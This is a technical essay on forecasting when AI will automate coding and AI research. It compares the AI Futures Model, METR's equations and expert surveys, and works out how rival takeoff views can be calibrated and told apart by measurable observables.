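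The AI Futures Model replaced it in December 2025 and gave later dates, mainly because it assumes that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. It simulates labour, compute and software over time, in a loop like the one in METR's two equations. Its three stages end, in turn, when AI automates coding, when AI matches the best human researcher's taste, and when improvement approaches its limits.

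In the coding stage, the model converts a time horizon into effective compute. Suppose the best AI has an 80% horizon of two hours and an Automated Coder needs one of a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one in April 2026. The horizon must then double about ten times. If it doubles every four months while effective compute grows 13-fold a year, each doubling requires 2.4 times as much effective compute, and ten doublings require about 5,000 times as much.

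The model uses that figure as the Automated Coder's compute requirement and calculates when effective compute will reach it. At constant growth this takes 40 months. It takes less time if AI help speeds up research, and more if chips or money run short. This improves on drawing a straight line through METR's chart, which accounts for neither the speedup nor the shortages.

The calculation is very sensitive to the shape of the trend. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite, so many forecasters expect each doubling to take less progress than the last. If each takes 10% less progress, ten doublings require only a 260-fold increase in effective compute, which takes 26 months at constant growth. The horizon is infinite by the time effective compute has grown 5,000-fold, which is when the ordinary exponential reaches one working year.

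The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can do all AI research and has taste equal to the best human researcher's. The stage's length depends on how good AI's taste already is when the Automated Coder arrives, how fast that taste improves, and how much fast coding helps when the company has limited compute for experiments.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh diminishing returns, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without extra compute. Some runs reach superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration fades until the company gets more compute. Since August 2026, the model has included the time a company needs to train a new system before it benefits from better algorithms, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

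### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, stopped relying on time horizon alone. They say it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and that even a very long finite horizon might not be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much easier each doubling is than the last. If the saving in the example above were 20% instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 20 months instead of 40.

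The August revision therefore lets a user set the Automated Coder's compute requirement from time horizon, coding speedup or revenue. The part of the model that combines human and AI coding has three settings:

- today's coding speedup
- the spread of difficulty among coding tasks, including whether there is a long tail of tasks that AI cannot yet do
- the level of capability at which AI can do all of them

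The extrapolated trend gives the level of capability when the measure is horizon or revenue. For coding speedup, the user enters how fast the speedup is rising today, and the model calculates the level from that rate.

All three forecasters combine the three methods to get their overall dates, giving coding speedup the most weight. They are more confident about which speedup corresponds to an Automated Coder than about which horizon or revenue does. They also expect growth in the speedup to stay closer to exponential, so the dispute about the shape of the curve matters less. But they acknowledge that time horizon is easier to measure. This matters when choosing a diagnostic observable, because knowing the speedup that corresponds to an Automated Coder is of little use if nobody knows the current speedup.

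With Kokotajlo's settings, the three methods give similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose all the settings and the methods share a projection of effective compute. If that projection is too fast, all three dates are too early.

### Working the three-parameter model

The simplest version of the coding speedup method needs no simulation. It assumes that the excess of the speedup over 1 grows exponentially, and gives the time to an Automated Coder as:

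months = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

U₀ is today's coding speedup, U* is the speedup that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and D is the number of months the excess over 1x takes to double. Subtracting 1 matters because a speedup of 1x means AI gives no help. If the speedup itself doubled every five months and were 2x today, it would have been 0.5x ten months ago, which means AI would have been halving engineers' speed.

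With Kokotajlo's medians of 2x, 20x and five months, this is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April 2026. The table shows the months remaining from mid-2026 for each starting value, at three doubling times.

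| Coding speedup today | Excess doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 | 89 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 27 |

At a doubling time of five months, uncertainty about today's speedup alone spreads the forecast over 31 months. Varying the finishing value from 10x to 40x changes the forecast by less than 11 months. A forecaster who wants a narrower range should therefore work on measuring today's speedup before arguing about what an Automated Coder would require.

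Staff surveys can give a better estimate of how fast the AI speedup is growing than of how large it is. Between two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, the reported speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x. The excess over 1x therefore grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they tripled the true excess in both surveys, the real speedup in April was 2x, which adds eight months at Kokotajlo's pace but leaves the doubling time unchanged. If they overestimated the excess by a larger factor in the second survey, the estimated doubling time is too short.

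Unlike in this formula, the excess in the full model grows faster as the Automated Coder approaches, because the few coding tasks left for people dwindle. Effective compute may also grow faster or slower than it does today. The full model puts the Automated Coder at a speedup of 32x in the median case. The forecasters chose 20x for the simple version because companies can also use AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. Using 32x there would add three and a half months.

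### Extrapolating revenue

The revenue method fits an exponential curve to the leading AI developer's annualised revenue as a function of its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points, which means tenfold growth a year with the index rising 15 points a year. Because the curve depends on capability rather than time, revenue growth in the model slows if chip supply slows AI progress and speeds up if AI accelerates research.

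The user then has to guess the leading company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder, because no experiment or survey can determine it. If that revenue is 20 times today's (an invented figure), the company gets there in 16 months at tenfold growth a year. The forecasters expect growth to slow and use a median of five- to sevenfold a year, which gives 18 to 22 months. If the revenue is 100 times today's, five- to sevenfold growth gives 28 to 34 months.

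The AI Futures Project tried a cruder version earlier, in December 2025. It started with frontier AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion, growing about fourfold a year, and extrapolated to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off long before reaching that size. The later version links revenue to capability and stops at a coding milestone, so its extrapolation is much shorter and easier to believe.

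Revenue's main advantage as an observable is that companies already record it, but it has serious weaknesses. It depends on prices, profit margins and the share of compute that a company uses to serve customers, none of which measures coding ability. A company that moved chips from research to serving customers would probably raise its revenue and slow its research, so the method would forecast an earlier date when it should forecast a later one.

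### Newer extrapolations and what each method outputs

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) added several simple extrapolations in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a larger progress speedup than was likely under the AI Futures Model. They forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, instead of the Automated Coder. Extrapolating the labour speedup reported by staff gives mid-2028. Extrapolating the share of research tasks at each level of automation inside Anthropic gives late 2027, and a straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027. None of the three allows for further acceleration from automation, which would bring the dates forward, but the labour speedup relies on self-reports, which may be too high.

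| Method | What it outputs | Who can measure the quantity behind it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend | Time horizon at each date | METR, and other evaluators with suitable tasks and access to the systems |
| *AI 2027* timeline model | Date of a superhuman coder | METR and other evaluators, through time horizon and RE-Bench scores |
| AI Futures Model, set by time horizon | Automated Coder date, horizon and coding speedup | The same evaluators for horizon |
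| AI Futures Model, set by coding speedup | Automated Coder date and coding speedup at each date | AI companies, through staff surveys; outside researchers, through studies of developers |
| Three-parameter model | Automated Coder date and coding speedup at each date | The same companies and researchers |
| AI Futures Model, set by revenue | Automated Coder date and the leading developer's revenue | Companies, in their accounts; Epoch AI, for the capabilities index |
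| Labour speedup extrapolation | Superhuman AI Researcher date and labour speedup | AI companies, through staff surveys |
| Automation level extrapolation | Superhuman AI Researcher date and share of research tasks at each level | Anthropic, for its own research |

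## Setting rival parameter values that all fit the past

People who disagree about takeoff usually state their views in general terms rather than as values of β or v. Some say that AI research will soon speed itself up at an increasing rate, others that something will always hold it back. To compare these views, a modeller must first translate each into a set of parameter values that its holder would accept and that reproduces the data so far.

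A workshop that CSET held in July 2025, with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society, is a good place to start. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants easily talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. Their report describes four pictures:

- Explosion: AI does a growing share of AI research, and its boost to productivity compounds from perhaps 20% to 10x, 100x and 1,000x.
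- Fizzle: AI's share grows in the same way, but research yields too little to keep the gains compounding, and capabilities plateau fairly early.
- Amdahl's law: AI automates some research work but never the rest, such as devising new research programmes or operating data centres, and that work limits the pace.
- Expanding pie: whenever AI takes over some of the work, further progress turns out to need a new kind of human contribution.

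### The four pictures as parameters

In METR's two equations, once AI does nearly all research tasks, doubling software efficiency cuts the share left to people by a factor of 2^v, which raises research output by a factor of 2^(αv). Diminishing returns slow growth by a factor of 2^β. If αv is greater than β, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even if the company adds no compute or staff, and progress explodes. If αv is smaller, each doubling takes longer and progress fizzles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, which Toner and colleagues cite for both scenarios, models the same two forces. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which favours an explosion.

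None of METR's own runs can produce an explosion on fixed compute, because αv is at most 0.23 within its ranges and β is at least 0.3. Kwa deliberately made the model conservative. To represent the explosion view, a user has to go outside those ranges or switch to the AI Futures Model, where research taste adds to the feedback. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements in taste alone make successive doublings faster in 38% of runs with Lifland's settings. The fizzle view is easier to represent, but software growth in METR's equation can slow without ever stopping, so a true plateau needs a limit on software gains like the one in *GATE*.

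To represent the Amdahl's law view, the user has to cap the automation share below 100%. METR's curve approaches 100%, and the AI Futures Model's curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI eventually automates all coding. With a cap of 80%, AI can multiply research labour by at most 5 if extra automated work can't substitute for the remaining 20%. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution between coding tasks (ρ = −2). If the same value applied to all research tasks, the limit would be 5^1.5, or about 11. Whether a labour speedup of 8x would refute a predicted 80% cap therefore depends on how much substitution the prediction allows.

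No model described so far can represent the expanding pie, because each works with a fixed set of tasks. One way to add it to METR's equations is to let E, the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, rise as AI improves. If new tasks cancel half of every gain in capability, the automation share rises as if v were half as large. If they cancel every gain entirely, the share stays constant. Someone who watches only the automation share can't distinguish an expanding pie from slow automation.

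### Calibrating every rival to the same past

According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but recalibrating it to newer data on compute and algorithms moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Anyone who compared the original settings with a recent rival could mistake the roughly ten-year effect of old data for a disagreement about the future.

Rival parameter values have to match past growth rates as well as today's. Suppose that software efficiency is growing fivefold a year, and that each year staff has doubled and compute has grown 2.6-fold, the rates METR assumes until 2029. Suppose also that α is 0.2, ζ is 0.7, and there is no automation. If β is 0.5, growth has been steady at fivefold a year. If β is 0.3, the annual rate a year ago was only 2.9-fold, and if β is 0.7, it was 24-fold. All three values match today's rate and lie within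 METR's range, but they imply very different past growth rates.

METR's note says a backtest is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025 and automation is the main effect in the model. That is right about v, but older data can still restrict β once the user has chosen α and ζ, at least for people who agree on how fast software improved. Someone who thinks software progress has sped up sharply since 2023 should choose a lower β than someone who thinks it has been steady.

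Parameter settings that fit the past perfectly can still produce different forecasts. The two settings below are invented, and the second gives labour more weight than METR would. In both, a year's growth in staff and compute raises research output about 2.2-fold, which is just enough to offset a year of diminishing returns, so both reproduce steady fivefold growth. The last two rows show what happens if AI then begins to halve the share of research left to people every year.

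| | Compute matters more | Labour matters more |
|---|---|---|
| α (labour) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| ζ (compute) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| β (diminishing returns) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yearly software growth before automation | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| One year after automation begins | 5.9-fold | 8.3-fold |
| Two years after | 6.3-fold | 10.4-fold |

Past data can't distinguish between these settings because staff and compute grew together. The labour-heavy setting also allows either explosion or fizzle. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.5, software growth on fixed compute accelerates if v is above 0.83 and slows if v is lower. Data from years without automation can't be used to estimate v.

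An approximation inside a model can also distort its calibration. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project corrected one that treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would have achieved without AI. The old version therefore underestimated the growth in effective compute behind the observed rise in time horizons. As a result, it overestimated how much later growth would raise them and predicted the Automated Coder too early. The error started small and grew as AI contributed more to progress.

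### Choosing the rivals and getting them approved

As with Davidson's compute gap, changing one parameter alone can misrepresent a view. In December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced an accelerating time horizon trend with a plain exponential one and kept his other settings, which delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. But he doubted that the other settings should stay the same. Someone who expects an exponential trend probably has a different idea of what a long horizon means, and therefore of how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent systems, even the exponential trend gave 2030.

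The same model links how fast AI improves at coding with how fast its research taste improves, so runs with an early Automated Coder also tend to have a fast takeoff. METR instead draws each parameter independently. Kokotajlo is not sure that early arrival and fast takeoff go together, because a later takeoff would begin with far more compute. Rivals may therefore also differ in how they link parameters, and the modeller should record any such link as an assumption alongside the values.

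Four or five rivals are enough for most disputes. Trying two values for each of METR's eight parameters would give 256 combinations, and hardly any would represent a view anyone holds. It is more useful to run a few dozen variants of each rival that also fit the past. If a predicted quantity varies as much among the variants of one rival as it does between rivals, it won't help decide between them.

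The people who hold a view should approve the parameter values used to represent it. At the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead each enter their own values. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen the simplified model's results before setting his values for coding speedup. They then adjust the output for things the model omits. Halstead, for example, lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Someone collecting settings from other people should ask for the values before showing those people the run, and should record any changes and outside adjustments separately. Readers can't tell from an adjusted final date which observable should change.

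Choosing parameter values on someone else's behalf can misrepresent their view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, expect AI to affect society slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They are often thought to expect AI progress to stall, but they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. The fizzle setting would therefore misrepresent them. Representing their view requires a model with a lag between developing AI and using it, which Davidson's lacks.

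### What researchers say would change their minds

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 people invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. In 22 of the interviews, the researcher discussed milestones or evidence that would change their view.

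Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews. Five interviewees mentioned a convincing demonstration, such as AI training a small model almost entirely by itself. Three mentioned growth in productivity, and three mentioned a measured gain from using AI, with one person naming a tenfold gain. Two would watch for companies keeping their best models to themselves. Existing takeoff and timeline models output time horizon and coding speedup, but they don't output individual demonstrations or decisions not to release an AI model.

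One researcher at a frontier company set a 40-hour time horizon as a milestone and estimated that it was perhaps five doublings away, at about four months each, which pointed to spring 2027. METR's measurements reached about 40 hours in November 2026, some months early, but this researcher already expected AI to automate research, so the milestone did not test the sceptical view.

The doubters' answers are more informative. A doctoral student who didn't think language models could have groundbreaking ideas named a new post-training method that AI both proposes and verifies at the scale of 30 billion parameters. A researcher at a large technology company would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if AI got better at judging research ideas in fields it had not trained on. Both answers are about having and judging ideas, which is research taste in the models' terms. Fifteen participants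 distinguished this from carrying ideas out.

Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and the first author alone developed the categories behind these counts. A more basic limit is that a person can name a milestone without committing to change their mind by any particular amount.

In August 2025, METR published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave the probability of a threefold acceleration, which the study defined as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018.

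The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups supposed that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, and the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Nearly all the change came from the superforecasters, whose odds rose about 2.5-fold while the experts' rose by 3%. The experts may have already expected AI to succeed at such projects. If so, a failure would have changed their forecasts much more than a success. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, since many of them already expected it by 2027.

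The medians could easily shift, because the study had 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, the study suggests that a well-chosen result could bring experts and superforecasters closer to agreement on whether AI progress will accelerate. It found no result that could do the same for their views on how acceleration would affect the world. The experts gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median probability above 18%, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close that gap.

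### Writing down what each setting forbids

Toner and colleagues doubt that data will decide between the views, because each camp can explain why contrary evidence is temporary. When AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress blame a lack of general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools that companies will soon improve. When AI automates a growing share of research tasks, the fast-progress camp sees a feedback loop. The slow-progress camp replies that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so AI is only approaching the next obstacle sooner. If no bottleneck has appeared yet, there may be none, or it may not have started to slow progress.

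Another account of the same workshop supports the objection. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, leading members of both camps say they spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none. Both camps thought AI might saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be much surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Those outcomes therefore couldn't count for or against either camp.

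In a model, explaining away a result means changing a parameter after seeing the data. Someone who doubts an explosion might raise the cap on automation from 80% to 90%, and someone who expects one might raise E enough to account for a slow year. This is sometimes justified, but a modeller can ask each person to write down beforehand what their setting rules out, and by when. Later changes are then visible, and each revised setting has to fit all the old data again. If someone has raised the cap three times, their case for having a cap at all is much weaker.

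The settings above supply such statements. An 80% cap with no substitution rules out a labour speedup above 5x at any date. An explosion setting with v = 1 and AI doing half of research tasks today implies that AI will do 93% of them a year from now if effective compute grows 13-fold. Someone who holds that setting might agree that a measured share below 80% would count against it. The fizzle setting is harder to test because it rules out software growth that keeps accelerating without extra compute or staff, and leading companies keep adding both.

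Published predictions are often too loose to use in this way. The AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, which rules out nothing until about 2035. *AI as Normal Technology* makes two sharper claims, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and that it will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading others to act against their own interests. Either claim could be disproved at any time, but no takeoff model has an output to compare with it. Kokotajlo came closer to a usable prediction in December 2025, when he wrote that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less evidence for longer ones. His prediction has a date, two thresholds and a quantity that the AI Futures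 Model now uses, and lacks only an estimate of how far each result should shift timelines.

Some evidence from biology suggests that people will honour such commitments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Forecasters recorded in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. After they learned the result and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates fell into a notably narrower range. Seeing the other forecasts may have caused part of this narrowing.

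The parties also have to agree on the measurement. When the AI Futures Project graded the predictions in *AI 2027*, the largest error was in how important the public would consider AI. The forecasters wondered whether they should have chosen a better survey, since AI does seem more prominent than it was a year earlier. They may be right, but anyone whose prediction fails can blame the measurement. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), including Toner and Narayanan, recommend giving AI long, messy real-world tasks and having people analyse a few attempts closely. More than one camp might accept this type of evidence, but the results depend on judgment, so the rivals would need to choose the judges in advance too.

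### How far this works for the expanding pie

The expanding pie picture is the hardest of the four to test because it is compatible with fast or slow progress and with a high or low coding speedup, as long as people remain central to research. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. That would support the view, but they don't say what would count against it.

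A company could make the view testable by measuring the automation share on two lists of tasks. One is a fixed list of today's research tasks, and the other is revised every year to include any new work people have taken on. The table assumes that AI can do half the tasks at the start and that effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

| Setting | Today's list after 1 year | Today's list after 2 years | Revised list after 1 year | Revised list after 2 years |
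|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast automation (v = 0.5), no new tasks | 78% | 93% | 78% | 93% |
| Slow automation (v = 0.25), no new tasks | 66% | 78% | 66% | 78% |
| Fast automation, new tasks cancel half the gain | 78% | 93% | 66% | 78% |
| Fast automation, new tasks cancel all of it | 78% | 93% | 50% | 50% |

The revised list distinguishes the second row from the third only when it is compared with today's list. If the shares on both lists reach about 93% after two years, the expanding-pie explanation has failed for that period. If the share on today's list reaches 93% while the share on the revised list stays near 50%, slow automation can't explain the difference.

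The weak point is deciding what counts as a new task. If researchers come to spend most of their time checking the work of AI agents, one side will call this a new kind of contribution, and the other will call it code review, which was on the list from the start. An outside panel could sort the tasks by rules both sides have accepted, without knowing which side each answer helps, but some cases will remain arguable.

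A second difficulty is that people who expect an explosion also expect new bottlenecks for now. In the joint essay in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* forecasters agree that, until AI can do virtually everything people can, whenever AI automates part of research, something else will hold it up, and people will probably be able to switch to other tasks. A gap between the two lists in 2027 would therefore count against an explosion only if its supporters had named a date by which the gap should close.

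Measures from outside AI research don't help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found little disagreement about when very small companies will reach very high valuations, a possible sign that people are becoming dispensable. The median expert, superforecaster and member of the public all gave dates between the end of 2031 and the end of 2033 for when at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion.

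The two lists can show whether new human work kept pace with automation over a given period, but not whether it always will. In a dispute about the next few years, supporters of the expanding pie could agree that two successive years without any substantial new human task would count against their view. Supporters of the explosion would have to name the year in which they expect the first such gap.

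## Running the rivals and finding where they separate first

Once every rival has parameter values that its holder accepts, the modeller can run them all and compare separation dates. The work has six steps:

1. Run each rival once at its central values and record every observable monthly.
2. Convert each output into the quantity that people publish. A model gives the rate of software growth at an instant, for example, while a measured rate compares two dates that are often a year apart.
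3. Estimate the measurement error and the delay before publication.
4. Record each observable's separation date.
5. Repeat with a few hundred random draws of each rival's uncertain parameters, keep the draws that fit the past, and record how much the separation dates vary.
6. Rank the observables by separation date plus publication delay.

Publication delays can change the ranking of observables. Suppose labour speedup separates two rival models after eight months, but the company takes three months to publish the survey that measures it. An observable that separates them after ten months and is available immediately would be more useful.

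### How large a gap is enough

Climate scientists face a similar problem when they ask how soon warming will stand out from natural swings in temperature. Hawkins and Sutton (2012), in *Time of emergence of climate signals*, define the time of emergence as the first year in which the ratio of signal to noise passes a threshold such as 1 or 2. The signal is the warming a climate model projects, and the noise is the standard deviation of temperature from one year to the next. For a separation date, the signal is instead the gap between two rivals, and the noise is the measurement error.

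Hawkins and Sutton calculated the date separately for each of 15 climate models instead of averaging the models first. The dates differed by at least 30 years in all three regions they examined, and by as much as 60 years in some. The models differed in noise as well as warming, and the standard deviation of the noise was up to three times as large in some models as in others. Giving every model the same median noise changed the dates but did not consistently narrow the spread. Someone comparing AI forecasts should therefore take as much care over the measurement error as over the rival models' parameters.

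The slowest-warming emissions scenario had a much wider range of dates than the others, because a gradual rise can cross a threshold at very different times in different models. For the same reason, rival models whose predictions diverge slowly will have uncertain separation dates.

### A worked run with time horizons

Two people can agree that time horizon will double in the next four months but disagree about what follows. One expects every later doubling to take four months too, while the other expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before. After t months, there will have been t/4 doublings at the constant pace and ln(1 − t/40) / ln 0.9 at the accelerating pace.

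| Months from now | Doublings at a constant pace | Doublings at an accelerating pace | Ratio of the two horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 6 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 13.2 | about 50 |
| 40 | 10 | infinite | infinite |

METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 6.5. The rival models' forecasts don't differ by that much until month 24, so time horizon can't separate them much before then.

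A gap as wide as the whole 95% interval spans almost four standard deviations, whereas Hawkins and Sutton's thresholds are only one or two. The next table shows what these lower thresholds would mean here, assuming that errors are bell-shaped on a log scale. A measurement counts as decisive if it is at least ten times as probable under the correct rival as under the other.

| Gap divided by standard deviation | Ratio of the horizons | Month reached | Chance that one measurement is decisive |
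|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 15 | 4% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 19 | 44% |
| 3.9 (the whole interval) | 6.5 | 24 | 92% |

A threshold of 1 is almost useless for settling an argument, though reaching it may be a good reason to start measuring more often. The strict threshold takes nine months longer to reach, but one measurement is then very likely to settle the question.

More precise measurement would help modestly. If METR's new tasks halved the error on a log scale, the strict threshold would be reached in month 19 instead of month 24. Another option is to fit a trend through many measurements. *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge* gives a formula for how long a steady trend takes to show through natural variability. If measurements are regular and their errors are independent, the wait is proportional to the error raised to the power 2/3, so halving the error shortens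 the wait by about 37%. However, errors in successive time horizons are not independent, because the measurements share many tasks.

The rivals would also be hard to tell apart in practice. Starting from a horizon of one working week, the constant pace reaches about 2,560 hours (roughly 1.3 working years) after 24 months, and the accelerating pace reaches about 16,600 (roughly 8 working years). An evaluator would need tasks of that length and a way to estimate how long people take to do them.

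### When a rival can change its settings afterwards

The two-year figure also assumes that someone who expects a constant pace sticks to a doubling time of four months. After seeing the data, that person could switch to a constant but faster pace. With the same starting horizon and a doubling time of three months, the constant curve stays within a factor of about 1.6 of the accelerating one for the whole two years, which is too close for METR's measurements to distinguish them. Past data don't rule out this change, since METR's trend for systems from 2024 onwards had a doubling time of 89 days.

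Statisticians already had a similar criterion for designing experiments. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) credits it to a 1975 paper by Atkinson and Fedorov, who used it to distinguish a constant from a quadratic curve. The experimenter assumes that one model is true and adjusts the other model's parameters to fit the data the first would produce as closely as possible. The best experiment is the one that leaves the largest misfit.

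For takeoff models, this means calculating two separation dates. The first assumes each model keeps its recorded settings. The second allows the losing model to be refitted within the limits its holder has accepted, and may be much later or never arrive. In the horizon example, the claim that the doubling time is four months can be tested within two years, but the claim that growth is exponential at some constant pace cannot.

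### Kwa's model and its ranges

The horizon example has a single observable. A dispute about research automation involves at least two, and Kwa's eight-parameter model is small enough to show how they respond. Dividing its first equation by software efficiency S gives the growth rate of software, which the runs below calculate at each step:

S′/S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

METR gives each uncertain parameter a triangular distribution, in which values near the ends of the range are least likely.

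| Parameter | METR's value or range | Value in the runs below |
|---|---|---|
| Software growth in January 2026 | 5-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| Automation share f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1/v, slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 | 1.5, 2.85 or 4.2 |
| β, diminishing returns | 0.3 to 1 | 0.3, 0.65 or 1.0 |
| α + ζ, combined returns to labour and compute | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 (α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7) |
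| α / (α + ζ), labour's share of those returns | 0.12 to 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Research labour L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | Doubles yearly |
| Compute C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly | Grows 2.6-fold a year |

The labour speedup in this model is 1/(1 − f), so a starting share of 0.375 gives 1.6x. The excess of the speedup over 1 is f/(1 − f), which is 0.6 at the start. Because the automation share follows a logistic curve, the excess grows in proportion to effective compute raised to the power v:

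labour speedup = 1 + 0.6 × (C × S)^v

Here C and S both start at 1. When effective compute grows at a steady rate, the excess grows exponentially, as it does in the AI Futures Project's simplest model. In the runs below, the excess doubles about every 5 months if 1/v is 1.5 and about every 14 months if 1/v is 4.2. Kokotajlo's median of 5 months is therefore close to the fastest automation that METR allows, though his figure is for coding speedup, not all research.

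### One step in full

Each run advances in steps of half a year. The growth rate of software changes during a step, so the calculation first estimates the rate at the midpoint and then applies that rate to the whole step. Here is the opening step with 1/v = 1.5 and β = 0.65:

1. Fivefold growth a year is a continuous rate of ln 5, or 1.609. After a quarter of a year at this rate, S is e^(0.25 × 1.609) = 1.495.
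2. Compute has grown to 2.6^0.25 = 1.270, so effective compute is 1.495 × 1.270 = 1.899.
3. The labour speedup is 1 + 0.6 × 1.899^(1/1.5) = 1.92.
4. Extra staff and compute multiply research output by 2^0.2 × 2.6^0.7 = 2.242 a year, or 1.224 in a quarter. The growth rate at the midpoint is therefore 1.609 × (1.92/1.6)^0.2 × 1.224 × 1.495^(−0.65) = 1.572.
5. Half a year at this rate raises S to e^(0.5 × 1.572) = 2.195. Compute is now 2.6^0.5 = 1.612, so effective compute is 3.54.
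6. The labour speedup after six months is 1 + 0.6 × 3.54^(1/1.5) = 2.4x. Repeating the calculation in item 4 for this date gives software growth of 4.8x a year.

The midpoint is worth calculating because, with β = 1.0, applying the starting rate to each whole step would put software growth after a year at 2.7x instead of 3.0x.

### What separates under each dispute

Four runs are enough to compare a dispute about automation velocity with one about diminishing returns. The first two rows of the table differ only in v, and the last two only in β. Software growth is the yearly rate at that moment.

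| Setting | Labour speedup after 1 year | Software growth after 1 year | Labour speedup after 2 years | Software growth after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast automation (1/v = 1.5, β = 0.65) | 4.2x | 4.9x | 19x | 5.3x |
| Slow automation (1/v = 4.2, β = 0.65) | 2.1x | 4.2x | 2.9x | 4.0x |
| Weak diminishing returns (1/v = 2.85, β = 0.3) | 2.7x | 9.3x | 6.6x | 17x |
| Strong diminishing returns (1/v = 2.85, β = 1.0) | 2.3x | 3.0x | 3.6x | 2.7x |

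A dispute about automation velocity shows first in labour speedup. After a year, the fast setting gives twice the speedup of the slow one, while software growth differs by only about 15%. Doubling the labour speedup multiplies research output by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15%, and diminishing returns offset part of that gain.

The two settings for diminishing returns separate first in software growth, which differs threefold between them after a year. Their labour speedups are then 2.7x and 2.3x, too close for any survey to distinguish reliably. The speedups are close because, although the setting with weak diminishing returns has about twice the software efficiency by then, a twofold difference in effective compute changes the excess speedup by only 27% at this velocity.

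No single observable is useful for both disputes. Two people who disagree about β could track labour speedup for a year, see almost exactly what both predicted, and wrongly conclude that the evidence favours neither.

### Checking that the rivals share a past

The two velocity settings have similar histories. A year before the start, they imply labour speedups of about 1.1x and 1.3x, which are too close to tell apart using old surveys.

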